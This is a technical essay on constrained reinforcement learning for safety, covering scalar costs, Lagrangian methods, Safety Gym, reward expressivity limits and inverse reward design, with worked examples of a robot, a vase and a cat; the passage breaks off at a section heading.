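# What is lost when safety requirements reach an agent only as a scalar cost

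## What a safety cost is and what else can carry a constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Designers usually want the agent to leave certain things alone while it works. A common way to convey this is a second number, the scalar cost, which the agent receives when it does something unsafe. A single number is easy to compute and optimise against, but it leaves out much of what the designer had in mind when choosing it, such as which object was at risk and whether the same concern applies to other objects nearby.

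The stock example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

The designer who wants to prevent this could attach a scalar cost of 1 to any contact with the vase. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that contact always breaks it. The designer could instead write a formal specification, a line of temporal logic meaning "always, not broken(vase)", which a program can check against any run. A third option is to supply demonstrations, which are recordings of safe crossings from which the robot has to work out what the person at the controls was avoiding. The designer could also write the constraint in ordinary language, such as "Keep clear of the vase; it is fragile and the owner cannot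 replace it." Model specs, the documents in which developers state how a language model should behave, contain sentences like this, often with reasons.

All four keep the vase safe if the robot learns them properly, but they lead to different behaviour when the room changes. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a designer who worries about the vase in advance can penalise breaking it, but that there may be many other ways to damage the room, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and nobody can list them all. The formula is just as narrow, though anyone who reads it can see what it covers. Demonstrations also leave gaps. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes an algorithm that infers what a person cares about from the state in which she left a room. When the vase stood far from any sensible path to her goal, the algorithm gave it a weight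 near zero, and the robot, whose own route crossed the vase, walked straight through it.

The sentence applies most widely, since "fragile" also covers the lamp, but only for an agent that already knows what fragile means. Breaking things also isn't always wrong. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares the vase with the eggs in an omelette, which the agent has to break to do its job. The paper handles the difference with numbers alone. Its penalty is larger than the gain from taking a shortcut through the vase but smaller than the gain from making the omelette, so a well-chosen number can make some distinctions that might seem to need a reason.

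A constraint can also pass from one of the four channels to another. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, start from written requirements such as "the pole shall never fall from the cart", rewrite them in a small formal language ("ensure p"), and then, before learning starts, turn each one into a scalar cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The step at which information is lost therefore matters, as well as the channel the designer began with.

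### The constrained problem

A few definitions first. A state, s, is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole. An action, a, is what the robot does next. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to every step from one state to the next, and the cost function does the same for harm. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that a policy earns on an average trip and J_C(π) for its average total cost. A constrained Markov decision process then poses this problem:

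$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here d is the cost budget, the largest expected cost the designer will accept. Fuller versions, such as the one in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), discount later rewards and costs and allow several cost functions, each with its own budget.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against simply subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too low, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, explains the alternative with a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision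 rate, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the fine until the car meets that rate.

That adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The algorithm works on a combined score,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

and alternates between two moves. It improves the policy at the current λ, and then it raises λ if the policy is over budget or lowers it if the policy is under. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to electrical power, and the multiplier settles the price separately for each vehicle and task.

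Now give the robot two routes. The short one pays 10 and breaks the vase with probability 0.1. The long one pays 7 and is safe. The budget is 0.05 breakages per trip. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, then

$$J_R = 10p + 7(1-p) = 7 + 3p, \qquad J_C = 0.1p$$

Reward rises with p, so the best policy uses the largest p the budget allows. The limit is 0.1p = 0.05, which gives p = 0.5, so the robot should in effect toss a coin before each trip. Its average reward is then 8.5.

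We can find the multiplier by loosening the budget slightly. At 0.06 breakages per trip, p can rise to 0.6 and the reward to 8.8. The extra 0.01 of budget raises the reward by 0.3, which is 30 per breakage. The best reward is 7 + 30d for any budget d up to 0.1, and the slope of that line is the multiplier. *CLAUSE* (2025) states more generally that, under standard conditions, the best reward improves with the budget at a rate equal to the optimal λ. Economists call this quantity a shadow price. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives an example with an objective in dollars and a resource in kilowatts, where the multiplier is in dollars per kilowatt. Here it is in reward per broken vase. Above a budget of 0.1 the multiplier falls to zero, because the robot can take the short route every time and still comply.

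The multiplier of 30 depends on the routes and the budget, not on what the vase is worth. If the long route earned the robot 4 instead of 7, the multiplier for the same vase under the same budget would be 60, because the robot would give up twice as much reward to avoid the vase. Replacing the vase with an heirloom would leave the multiplier unchanged unless the designer also changed the safety cost or the budget.

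The price has another limitation, which shows up as soon as someone fixes it and lets the robot choose:

| Price per breakage | Short route, net of the price | Long route | Robot's choice | Breakages per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 7 | always short | 0.1 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 | indifferent | anywhere from 0 to 0.1 |
| 40 | 6 | 7 | always long | 0 |

No fixed penalty singles out the coin toss. Below 30 the robot breaks too many vases, above 30 it gives up reward it could have had, and at exactly 30 every policy ties. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is a general feature of some constrained problems, not only of toy examples. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed weighting of rewards singles out the policy that does so. In such cases,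 a learning algorithm oscillates. The penalty multiplier rises until the policy flips to the safe extreme, then falls until the policy flips back. The agent meets the constraint on average over time, but if training stops at an arbitrary moment, the current policy isn't guaranteed to be a good one.

The budget limits an average, so the optimal robot breaks about 50 vases over 1,000 trips and still satisfies the constraint. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same point about agents that handle user requests: a bound on expected cost does not directly express compliance on each request. Zhao and colleagues survey the stricter alternative, in which the cost must stay below a limit at every step. In their example, a robot may let go of a glass only once the glass is on a stable surface. If a rule of this kind protected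 the vase, only the long route would be allowed, and its reward is 7.

### The cost function and the cost samples

Everything so far assumed that the cost function was available. The designer has this function, a rule that assigns a cost to every possible step, including steps that no robot will ever take, and that is often only a few lines of code. But the agent has only cost samples, the numbers returned for the steps it took.

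*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) makes a parallel point about reward. Somebody has to program the reward function, but the agent usually receives it as a black box. The agent can query it for the current situation but can't see its structure or the ideas behind it. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot in an office must pick up coffee and deliver it without stepping on the decorations. A person reading the program can see the two stages and the prohibition, but an agent that learns only from the program's output has to infer them from ones and zeros.

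Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that dynamic programming, the older method for such problems, needs the reward function and the probability of every transition, while reinforcement learning needs only sampled steps. That makes reinforcement learning usable where it is easier to build a simulator than to write down a model. But the agent then knows the cost function only as far as its experience extends.

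In the vase example, the robot can learn very little from experience. A robot that takes the short route ten times has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of breaking nothing, in which case its record is ten zeros. A robot that happens to start with the long route and sticks to it records only zeros. Both records are identical to those of a robot in a room with no vase.

A safety cost can also arrive too late to warn the agent. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, note that the collision cost in driving benchmarks typically appears only at the moment of collision. They tried to provide an earlier signal using scores from CLIP, a pretrained model that rates how well an image matches a piece of text. The catastrophe rate in their hardest traffic setting fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. However, they found no evidence on another benchmark that the scores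 anticipated collisions, so advance warning may not explain the improvement.

The cost samples also stop when training ends. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) observes that in constrained methods the scalar cost, like the reward, reaches the policy through training. After training, the policy has only what it learned from those samples to guide it.

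Suppose a sleeping cat lies on the short route, next to the vase, and hitting it carries the same penalty of 1. The robot's camera may well distinguish the cat from the vase, but the cost signal is 1 for either accident. A robot that uses its whole budget of 0.05 on the cat therefore complies just as fully as one that uses it on the vase. The designer could raise the cat's penalty to 100, so that one cat counts as much as 100 vases, or give the cat a separate cost and budget. Neither change would encode the fact that the cat is alive, so neither would give the robot a reason to avoid hitting a dog.

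Some of this loss may come from habit rather than from scalar costs as such. Ray and colleagues' benchmark, which includes vases among its hazards, reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard at each step, along with an aggregate cost. In their experiments, they combined all the hazards into a single constraint, with a cost of 1 for any unsafe interaction "regardless of source". The training set-up therefore discarded the simulator's information about which object the robot had hit.

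### Three questions and three kinds of loss

The vase and the cat raise three questions, and the four channels differ on each. Does a constraint learned from some hazards extend to hazards absent from training, so that a robot trained around vases also avoids an aquarium? Can anyone, including the agent, tell why an action counts as unsafe? Should the agent already have concepts such as "fragile" and "alive" from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data before any safety training?

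The answers depend on how the information was lost. Some of it cannot be expressed as a cost, because the algorithm only adds costs up and compares the total with a budget. One can encode any text as a very long number, but the algorithm would still treat that number as an amount. A larger penalty can reflect how much the designer minds, but it cannot convey a fact such as "the owner cannot replace it."

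Other information can be expressed as a cost but never reaches the agent. For example, the cost function may contain a line about aquariums. If no training room had one, the agent never received a number from that line and cannot infer that the line exists from the numbers it did receive. The remedy is more samples, or letting the agent read the function.

In the remaining kind of loss, an agent can recover a good part of the missing information by considering what could have produced the number. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, mentions an early form of this idea, in which the agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested a newer form on five of those environments. A language model planned a route and received a single bit for each step, indicating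 whether it was dangerous. The model never saw the hidden safety score. After every three attempts, it reviewed the warnings and wrote itself a set of rules in plain English.

In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. That route earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a slightly longer detour earns 43 on both. With the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule that entering the box's cell "from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe", and it typically settled on the detour. When Gallego withheld the warnings and let the model reflect on reward alone, it typically pushed the box into the corner.

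That is much more than one bit per step. The rule names the object and even the direction of approach, and a person can read and correct it. But the designers penalised the push because nobody can undo it, and the rule doesn't mention that. The environments are simple, and Gallego reports that the method needed a rich description of how each world works. With a minimal description, the agents could not conceive of another path and the warnings became noise. The rules also cover only failures that the agent has already run into, so interpretation could not help where no cost signal arrived. The model also came with substantial prior knowledge of grid puzzles and of safety. That knowledge was not enough by itself, since the versions without warnings did worse in most of the environments, but Gallego leaves open how much of each rule came from the bits and how much from pretraining.

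## The view that a separate cost signal is enough

Reinforcement learning rests on an assumption called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook states it as the idea that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that perception, language and the other abilities of an intelligent agent could all arise because they help it to collect reward. On this view, a designer who wants a robot to be careful around vases has to get the reward right, and the robot will then learn whatever it needs to know about vases.

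Constrained reinforcement learning keeps most of this framework but uses two numbers, a reward and a cost. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* sets out the mathematics, and in 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. They consider the range of constraints that a well-designed cost function can express "quite vast", and treat this as a corollary of the reward hypothesis.

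Their argument starts from engineering practice. Safety engineers reduce harm by keeping a system away from hazards, and such a requirement usually has a point at which it is satisfied. If a robot arm stays a metre away from its operator, a second metre adds little. A cost budget marks that point, whereas a plain weighted sum of objectives would keep rewarding the robot for extra distance.

A separate safety cost can also be reused across tasks. In an example from Ray and colleagues, a reward for assembling widgets may be useless for assembling doodads, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They conjecture that agents will therefore learn constraints more easily and carry them from task to task.

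The designer can also check the result without understanding the agent, because anyone with the log can recalculate the cost. Ray and colleagues recorded the average cost per step over the whole of training, including harm done while learning, and ranked every agent that exceeded its cost budget below every agent that kept to it. The agent also needs no concept of fragility. The networks in these experiments had two layers of 256 units, which is far too few to represent much about what a vase is.

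Critics say that constraints only move the problem elsewhere, because somebody still has to write the cost function and a mistake in it will make the agent unsafe. Ray and colleagues accept that hand-written costs can fail. They argue that constraints are compatible with techniques for learning a reward from human data, since those techniques can learn a cost just as well.

### How PPO-Lagrangian works

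Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost and the adjustable multiplier λ. It repeats the following round many times:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the reward and cost of every step. In Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues built, a round usually covered 30,000 steps in episodes of 1,000.
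2. Two extra networks predict how much reward and how much cost are still to come from each state. Comparing the predictions with what happened gives each action two scores, called advantages. A^R is how much more reward the action brought than expected, and A^C is how much more cost.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with a high A^R become more likely and actions with a high A^C less likely, with λ as the weight on cost.
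4. It compares the average cost of the round with the budget d and changes λ by a multiple η of the difference.

Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. Up to constant factors, the third step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A^R,\ \text{clip}(\rho)\,A^R)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\rho A^C,\ \text{clip}(\rho)\,A^C)\big]$$

where clip(ρ) holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in a single round, which is what keeps the steps small. The fourth step is

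$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

In the vase example, this rule makes λ oscillate around 30. Suppose λ is 27 and η is 100. The robot always takes the short route and is 0.05 over budget, so λ rises by 5 to 32. The robot then always takes the long route and is 0.05 under budget, so λ falls back to 27.

A neural network doesn't jump between extremes like this, but the multiplier still reacts only after violations have raised the average cost. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe a lag in which the agent stays unsafe while λ is small and becomes overcautious once λ has grown large. Their algorithm adds an extra penalty whenever the policy exceeds its cost limit. The penalty is smaller where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the network, because a strong push there would overshoot. They prove that this leaves the solutions of the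 original problem unchanged, and their agents returned to safety faster on navigation and locomotion benchmarks.

### What Safety Gym found

Ray and colleagues compared the Lagrangian method with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which co-author Joshua Achiam had introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO looks for the best small change to the policy that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. It calculates the penalty from scratch each time, whereas the Lagrangian method slowly adjusts a multiplier. In theory, this should keep the agent close to its budget throughout training.

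The test used three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged walker) in 18 environments with hazards. The budget was 25 costly steps per 1,000-step episode. The table shows averages at the end of training as percentages of those for ordinary PPO, which ignores costs. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO, and CPO is based on it.

| Algorithm | Reward earned | Cost above the budget | Average cost over training |
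|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

CPO earned more reward, but by breaking the constraint in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in its approximations and note that the finding contradicts the 2017 paper. They tuned each algorithm by hand, ran each one only three times per environment, and left out a failure predictor that the original CPO experiments had used, so the comparison doesn't settle how well CPO performs. It did show that the simpler method could keep a learning agent near its budget.

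PPO-Lagrangian gave up three quarters of the reward. On the four-legged robot, it stayed close to its cost budget but earned no reward, whereas ordinary PPO had learned to walk.

Safety Gym provides less evidence on whether constraints carry over. It shuffles the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorise a route, but the kinds of hazard stay the same. The robot also has a separate set of distance sensors for each kind, such as vases or pillars, so it would detect an aquarium as a vase only if a programmer had labelled it as one. In one group of environments, the designers put a vase in the room but attached no cost to hitting it. Ray and colleagues suggested two experiments on transfer, one that changes the safety requirements but keeps the task and one that changes the task but keeps the requirements, and left both to future work. They also point out that agents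 of this type have to keep having accidents to learn about them.

### A pretrained robot trained on costs

The agents in Safety Gym began with untrained networks. Many newer robots begin with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual training as pretraining on images and text, followed by fine-tuning on recordings of robots doing tasks. Trial and error on a physical robot is expensive, and its mistakes have physical consequences.

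In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with SPOC, a model pretrained on millions of frames of expert behaviour in simulated homes, and trained it further by trial and error in simulation. The three tasks were finding an object, picking one up and fetching one. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Two costs, each with its own budget, covered safety. The robot cost covered collisions with walls and other fixed structures. The object cost was 0 if everything unrelated to the task stayed where it was, 1 if one such object shifted or turned by more than a set amount, and 2 if two or more did. Because an agent learns only from the accidents it has, the team also tried to provoke a wide variety of unsafe behaviour during training.

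Zhang and colleagues mainly compared their method with FLaRe, an earlier method that also fine-tunes a pretrained robot model by reinforcement learning but has no safety term. They report that total cost fell by 83.58% on average while task success rose by 3.85%. Cost fell most in the worst cases, which the project page for *SafeVLA* calls extreme failures, where it was 2.20, against 71.68 for FLaRe. So, unlike in Safety Gym, greater safety did not have to reduce task success.

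To test the robot outside its training data, Zhang and colleagues combined the three tasks with four visual changes, including new lighting, materials and colours. The gains in safety held up across all twelve combinations. But these changes affect how a room looks, so the results don't show how the robot would respond to a kind of danger for which it had never received a cost.

The object cost is nevertheless better designed for transfer than a penalty on vases. It defines harm as the movement of something that should have stayed put, so it applies to an aquarium even if nobody thought of aquariums. The best argument for hand-written costs is probably that a designer can often describe a bad outcome more broadly than any list of objects. But the broad definition also causes errors. Nudging a cushion incurs the same cost as knocking over a vase, and toppling five things at once incurs no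 more than toppling two. A robot that drips water into an electrical socket incurs no cost, because no object has moved.

SafeVLA and FLaRe both began with pretrained models, yet FLaRe's robot still did a great deal of damage. Pretraining alone was evidently not enough to make the robot careful, so the drop in cost is largely due to the training with costs. The cause of the robustness to new lighting and colours is less clear. A network pretrained on millions of images may recognise a table under any light, and any behaviour that relies on that recognition, safe or unsafe, would then survive the change. Separating the effect of pretraining from that of the costs would require training the same network from scratch on the same costs and testing it under the same visual changes. A further test would replace the vases with something the robot had never been penalised for touching.

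Later work makes this harder to judge. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises Lagrangian training for failing to remove some violations or making the robot too cautious, and reports 57% less cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher. It changed the learning rule and also took its safety scores from a pretrained vision-language model, which grades scenes against a written rubric. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained problem and uses a video model to predict the costs of an action before the robot takes it. In both cases the robot still learns from a number, but a pretrained model now helps produce it.

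### What a single reward cannot express

Singh and Precup, two of the four researchers who wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote a paper the same year that found limits to what a reward can express. That paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), considers rewards that depend only on the current step. It defines a task in several ways, the simplest being a set of acceptable policies, and examines whether some reward makes those policies better than all the others. For some tasks, no such reward exists.

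One of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller version shows why this fails. Suppose a robot crosses two rooms and may pass to the left or the right of the table in each, but has to keep to the same side in both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for going left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. Then

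$$(L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2) = (L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2)$$

The two acceptable trips are on the left of the equation and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. If each acceptable trip earned more than each unacceptable one, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are equal. The difficulty disappears if the robot's state includes the side it chose first, because the reward in the second room can then depend on that choice. Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues developed, add this kind of memory systematically.

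Such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Finally, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer may need to know in advance where the agent will be.

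Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test that requires the reward to rank all policies in the designer's order, including the bad ones. Their reason is that training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to distinguish between the imperfect policies that training does find.

Their first theorem shows that, when a designer has several objectives, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the objectives can too. This rules out "maximise one thing subject to a threshold on another", except in degenerate cases where every policy meets the threshold, no policy gets beyond it, or the two objectives rank policies identically. It also generally rules out putting safety strictly first and using reward only to break ties.

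The vase shows what goes wrong. If the robot takes the short route with probability p and pays a price λ per breakage, its average score is

$$7 + 3p - 0.1\lambda p = 7 + (3 - 0.1\lambda)\,p$$

This is a straight line in p, so the best p is always 0 or 1, except at a price of exactly 30, where the line is flat. The designer, however, ranks p = 0.5 highest. Above 0.5 the robot is over budget, so lowering p is an improvement, but below 0.5 lowering it further only wastes reward. Any other pair of rewards for the two routes would also give a straight line, so none can reproduce this ranking.

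A designer might prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The natural way to teach an agent this caution is to give it a second reward whose total is a curved function of the first reward's total, so that each extra unit counts for less as the total grows. Skalse and Abate also prove that, under the usual discounting, no such reward exists if it has to work for every possible course of events. A designer who thinks that ten breakages in one afternoon are more than ten times as bad as one would face the same obstacle.

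They also introduce modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to return, but it must avoid places from which it couldn't.

Suppose the cellar door in one building locks behind anyone who passes through it. The designer can put a cost on using that door, and the robot will follow the instruction exactly. In the next building, the cellar door opens from both sides and the pantry door locks, so the same cost penalizes using a harmless door and leaves the trap unpenalized. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can stand in for a modal task in any one known environment, but that no single reward can do so in all environments unless the task was not really modal. To write the right reward, the designer would have to work out every trap in advance,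 which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

One can dispute whether designers should want such instructions. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. But this criticism doesn't apply to Skalse and Abate's second example, which is avoiding states from which an accident could quickly follow. A robot trained that way has a margin of safety if its simulator underestimated a danger.

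### How far the replies go

Skalse and Abate themselves offer one reply. If a task is a single policy that always does the same thing in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. The designer can give the agent a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. The reward hypothesis then holds in a narrow sense, but the designer has to know the right action in every state before training starts. This reward also scores all mistakes the same, so a half-trained agent has no reason to prefer pausing in the doorway to driving into the vase.

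A better reply is that these theorems concern a single reward, while constrained reinforcement learning uses two signals. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can't express objectives such as "maximise reward subject to a cost budget", and they cite existing algorithms that solve them. They also cite a 2022 proof by Miura that, for tasks defined by which policies are acceptable, constrained problems can express strictly more than single rewards.

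The two rooms illustrate this. Suppose the first cost is 1 for going left in the first room and 1 for going right in the second. The second cost is 1 for each of the opposite choices, and both budgets are 1. Keeping to one side adds 1 to each cost, which is within budget, while switching sides adds 2 to one of them, which is over. Two costs can therefore enforce a rule that one reward could not, at least for a robot that doesn't randomise. A robot that tosses a coin in each room switches sides half the time but still meets both budgets, because each cost averages 1.

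That loophole comes from averaging, and the per-step limits that Zhao and colleagues survey are one way to close it. In one method, a learned critic estimates how dangerous a proposed action is, and the policy keeps proposing actions until the critic accepts one. But methods that guarantee safety throughout training tend to need substantial prior knowledge of the environment, and where a critic has to learn from data, its errors weaken the guarantee.

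Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, keep the total budget but make it binding on every run. They add the remaining budget, z, to the state, so that the agent can see how much it has left. It starts at d and shrinks with each cost l:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma}$$

Here γ is the discount factor for costs. If z ever drops below zero, the task cost becomes infinite. This rule makes the constraint part of an ordinary problem that any standard algorithm can work on. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best action then depends only on the current state and the remaining budget.

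Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips with a budget of 50 vases and no discounting. The coin-tossing robot from the constrained problem breaks 50 on average, so it breaks more than 50 in nearly half of runs. A robot that can track its remaining budget takes the short route until it has broken 50 vases, typically after about 500 trips, and then takes the long route for the rest of the run. It never exceeds the budget, and its average reward is still about 8.5 per trip.

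In practice the penalty has to be a large finite number, so Sootla and colleagues can solve the exact problem only approximately. Even so, the formal objections are weaker against a separate cost than against a single reward. A separate cost can express thresholds, and with some additions to the method it can also protect individual runs. Modal tasks, which depend on what is possible, are still difficult. The method in *ShieldVLA* partly addresses them by estimating the region within which the robot can still stay safe. The costs mark which outcomes are bad, and the robot learns from experience which states lead to them.

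### One bit per step

None of these repairs adds to what the designer tells the agent when something goes wrong. A cost of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per step, and it carries that much only if both values are equally likely. If a fraction q of steps incur the cost, the average is at most

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A Safety Gym agent that is exactly on budget incurs a cost on 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. Its cost signal then carries about 0.17 bits per step and no more than 169 bits per episode, roughly the size of 21 characters of plain text. This amount falls as the agent becomes safer, and an agent that has stopped making mistakes learns nothing more from its costs.

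Defenders of the cost signal can fairly answer that its information adds up over a long training run. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, which at that rate could supply 1.7 million bits. That may well be enough to learn the edges of the hazards in familiar kinds of rooms. Designers can also make the signal carry more information. The object cost in SafeVLA has three values, so it carries up to 1.58 bits, and a separate cost for each of Safety Gym's five kinds of hazard would carry up to five bits.

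But a separate cost signal doesn't show an agent why something is costly. The agent can notice that costs tend to follow contact with vases, more easily if vases have their own cost, but it can't tell whether the designer was worried about the vase, the robot or the water on the floor. Suppose that in training it receives a cost of 1 for touching a vase and 1 for touching a pillar. It might have learned to touch nothing but its goal, to avoid contact that does damage, or to avoid those two shapes. The first rule would keep it away from both a cushion and an aquarium, the second only from the aquarium, and the third from neither. All three fit the training costs exactly, so which one it learns depends on the network's biases, unless the agent treats the cost as evidence of what the designer wanted, as a method called inverse reward design does with rewards.

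## The view that a cost is evidence of what the designer meant

An agent that receives a cost of 1 for touching a vase and 1 for touching a pillar can treat those numbers as the full statement of what to avoid. It can also infer what the designer wanted from the choice of those numbers for those rooms. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed this second approach for rewards in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The same reasoning applies to a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

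In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and checks that the robot behaves well in her training environment. She never thinks of lava, so she doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But if the robot knows that Alice tested her reward only on dirt and grass, it has no reason to conclude that she is indifferent to lava.

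Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In the same way, the robot considers why Alice chose that reward function over the others she could have written.

### The likelihood and the posterior

Describe a route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), which here are the numbers of cells of each terrain that it crosses. A reward function is then a list of weights w, one per terrain, and the reward for a route is the sum w·φ(ξ). Alice has the true weights w\* in mind but writes down w̃, which may differ. The method assumes that she is likely to write a given w̃ to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment M̃:

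$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here φ̃ is the average list of features the robot collects in training when it follows w̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. At β = 0 she writes one at random, so the robot learns nothing from it, while at a high β she nearly always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible set of true weights:

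$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

P(w\*) is the prior, the robot's belief before it saw Alice's reward. Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written, so that a set of weights doesn't become more probable just because it makes all behaviour look good. Computing Z exactly would mean planning a route for every possible reward function, so the researchers approximate it. In one approximation, the robot works out what it would do in training under Alice's reward, treats that behaviour as an expert's demonstration, and applies a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

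### Lavaland by hand

A small version of the experiment shows what the robot can and can't learn. Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target. One crosses six cells of dirt, and the other crosses two of dirt and two of grass. Alice wrote a reward that sends the robot along the dirt. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that she chose between just two reward functions, one for each route, and that β is 1. The robot knows that a dirt cell is worth −1 but not what grass (g) or lava (ℓ) is worth. The probability that Alice would choose as she did is

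$$\frac{e^{-6 + 0\cdot\ell}}{e^{-6 + 0\cdot\ell} + e^{-2 + 2g + 0\cdot\ell}}$$

This comes to 0.88 if g is −3 and 0.12 if g is −1. A robot that began by thinking these two values equally likely is now 88% sure that Alice strongly dislikes grass. No training route crosses lava, so ℓ is always multiplied by zero. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of ℓ, and the posterior on ℓ is the same as the prior.

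The robot now faces a new environment, where the straight route crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight cells of dirt. In this example, the prior gives equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +5.

| Worth of a lava cell | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| +5 | +2 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −4.7 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −13 | −8 |

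The literal robot uses Alice's implicit weight of 0 and goes straight. So does a robot that averages over its uncertainty, since planning with an average is the same as planning with a single, certain set of weights. The inference therefore doesn't protect the robot until it is combined with risk-averse planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose worst case is best:

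$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w\,\in\,\text{sample}} w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

This robot compares −13 with −8 and takes the detour.

In their trials, taking the worst case separately for each cell worked better than taking it once for the whole route, which requires a single sampled set of weights to capture the worst case for every terrain at once. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature leaves an ordinary planner's choice unchanged but can alter which option looks worst. If the starting position is set to zero, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Setting the average features from training to zero worked best, and it makes the robot prefer routes like those it took in training.

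### Four tests, two of them without a lava feature

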